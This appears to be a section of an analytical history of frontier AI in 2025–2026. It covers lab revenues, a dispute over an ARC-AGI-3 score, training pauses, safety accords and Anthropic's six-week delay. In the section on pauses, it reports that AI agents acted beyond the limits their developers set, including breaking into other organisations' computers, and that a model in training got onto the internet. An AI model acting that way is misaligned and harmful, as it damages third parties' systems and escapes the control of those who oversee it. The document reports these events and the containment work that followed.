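A simpler explanation for the spending is that customers were paying. OpenAI's revenue rose from an annual rate of about $6 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to its finance chief. On 29 September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the rate was close to $70 billion. Anthropic put its own annual rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to a single source quoted by Reuters. The latest figures are uncertain, but even if both are a third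 too high, the two companies had grown faster than almost any others of their size.

That gives the four large technology firms an ordinary reason to build data centres, though it covers only part of the spending. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in about $135 billion a year before expenses, roughly a fifth of the $700 billion that the four firms may have spent in 2026. If the two companies tripled their revenue again, they would be taking in about $400 billion a year. OpenAI had more than tripled its own revenue in the nine months before the Axios report. A lender needs to believe only that this growth will last another year or two, which is a much weaker assumption than that AGI is coming.

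OpenAI's valuation roughly shows how the balance between promise and revenue changed. In April 2025, investors valued the company at $300 billion, or 50 times its annual rate of revenue at the end of 2024. In September 2026, according to Bloomberg, it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, or 20 times the annual rate of revenue that Axios reported. The first ratio is somewhat too high because revenue had already grown by April. Even so, the later valuation seems to have depended more on existing revenue and less on revenue that investors had to imagine. The lower ratio can also mean that they expected slower growth from a much larger company.

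This fits Brown and Michael's argument that promises matter most before there is a product. OpenAI had almost nothing to sell when Microsoft first invested in it in 2019, so its mission must have counted for more then than in 2026. The revenue also depends on the earlier promises, because without them, perhaps nobody would have paid for the research behind the products. The revenue explanation is therefore strongest for the years after 2023, and it cannot replace the label, or the promise behind it, as an explanation for earlier years.

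### Whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI

In September 2026 the old term "AGI" came back in an argument over a score on ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. In July the best score was about 30%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

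The foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers during a game. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Next Web wrote that "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model". A harness is the software around a model. The Spanish newspaper Expansión used the headline "AGI has arrived" for an article that reported that the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this.

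Both scores are real, but they serve different purposes. Testing Astra with the software that comes with it shows what a customer can get out of it. To compare how well Astra and its rivals learn unfamiliar things, a tester should give them all the same software. Neither score settles whether Astra was AGI, because a person's work includes a great deal that small games don't test. A few years earlier, the answer could have decided who owned what under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but by September 2026 hardly any money depended on it.

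Astra had no visible effect on how fast its rivals worked. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but both companies must have trained these models well before Astra came out. Astra could at most have changed the announcement dates, and there is no evidence that it did. ChatGPT, a far weaker system, had sped Google up because Google was holding back in 2022. In 2026, every large developer was probably already working about as fast as it could.

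### What stopped, and for how long

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or put off that year. Its entries come from the companies' own statements, except the shelved release, which The Wall Street Journal reported.

| Company | What stopped | When | For how long |
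| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | At least ten days |
| Anthropic | Riskier training exercises, and cybersecurity tests by outsiders | Disclosed 31 August | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Late September | About a week |
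| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | No new date reported |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next main model | From November | At least six weeks |

On 19 August Siegler compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He added that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Without one, companies kept releasing new models. xAI had released a new version of Grok on 12 August, and in the first three days of September Anthropic released a new Claude model and OpenAI began to offer Astra.

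The late-September pause sounded the most drastic but was one of the shortest. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced that it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, because a model in training had got onto the internet on 20 September. Training started again on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted between six and eleven days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, which gave many people the impression that the pause was much longer.

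The causes of these pauses are clearer than those of most events in this history, because OpenAI gave its reasons at the time and the dates fit. But the incidents may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's safety rules already required stronger protection for any model that reached the highest level of cybersecurity risk, and in early August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. Some delay would therefore have been likely even if no agent had misbehaved. The incidents probably lengthened the pauses and certainly made them more public.

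Other companies mostly did not follow. On 15 September Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Neither Google nor xAI is known to have paused training.

### Agreement on everything except speed

By August people were discussing "pacing the frontier", which was also the title of a letter. On 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

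They adopted the step that a company can take alone without falling behind. Evaluators make a company easier to trust and need not slow it down, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't.

Governments also avoided the question of speed. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the one-page accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Crowell & Moring note that Trump called the approach "self-policing", and that in June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. Siegler had thought that scheme might slow development.

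When officials met the signatories on 3 December, they agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and that a committee of its board should review its compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones limits how large a model a company may train or how soon it may train one.

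In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Trump had already said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted America to keep its lead.

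Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Global Times quoted Xi calling on the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control.

Neither government eased the contest over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese firms could otherwise rent abroad. Analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) thought Trump had made few concrete gains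 from his three meetings with Xi that year. The dialogue could still help if an incident looked like an attack, but that would make the race less dangerous without slowing it.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The most expensive step came at the end of November. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the longest and costliest stage in building a language model. Amodei announced the delay in a second essay on pacing the frontier and said that no incident had caused it. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and more confidence that it would behave as intended, and would wait past January if it needed more time.

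UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the delay. He also set out five principles for a federal law, because he thought voluntary measures by single companies were not enough. Companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and each release, and regulators could ban a model that was too dangerous. According to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), he wanted the law to limit how fast AI systems improve themselves and to let regulators halt the training of frontier models.

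Anthropic was in a better financial position to do this than most companies. Its initial public offering on 19 November had raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. It could also meet strict rules more easily than a new competitor could. But delaying its main product just after listing risked annoying shareholders, so the delay is better evidence of Amodei's beliefs than either essay.

Altman and Brockman replied the same day. They proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raising that limit as safety methods improved. They also said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it and lose human control, and that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). They did not offer to match the six weeks. Earlier in November, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it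 placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk.

How much time the delay gives everyone else depends on those rivals. If Anthropic would have been first to reach some level of ability, with the next company L weeks behind, then a delay of *d* weeks holds back the frontier by

min(*d*, L)

With d = 6, the world gains the full six weeks if the next company is two months behind, two weeks if it is two weeks behind, and nothing if another company is level or ahead. Amodei said that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. The gain could therefore be anywhere from zero to six weeks, minus any time Anthropic recovers by continuing its research.

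The full six weeks would be slightly longer than Christiano's estimate of the time ChatGPT's release had saved, and slightly shorter than Habryka's. But ChatGPT pushed many companies to move at once, while by early December no other company was known to have postponed a training run because Anthropic had.
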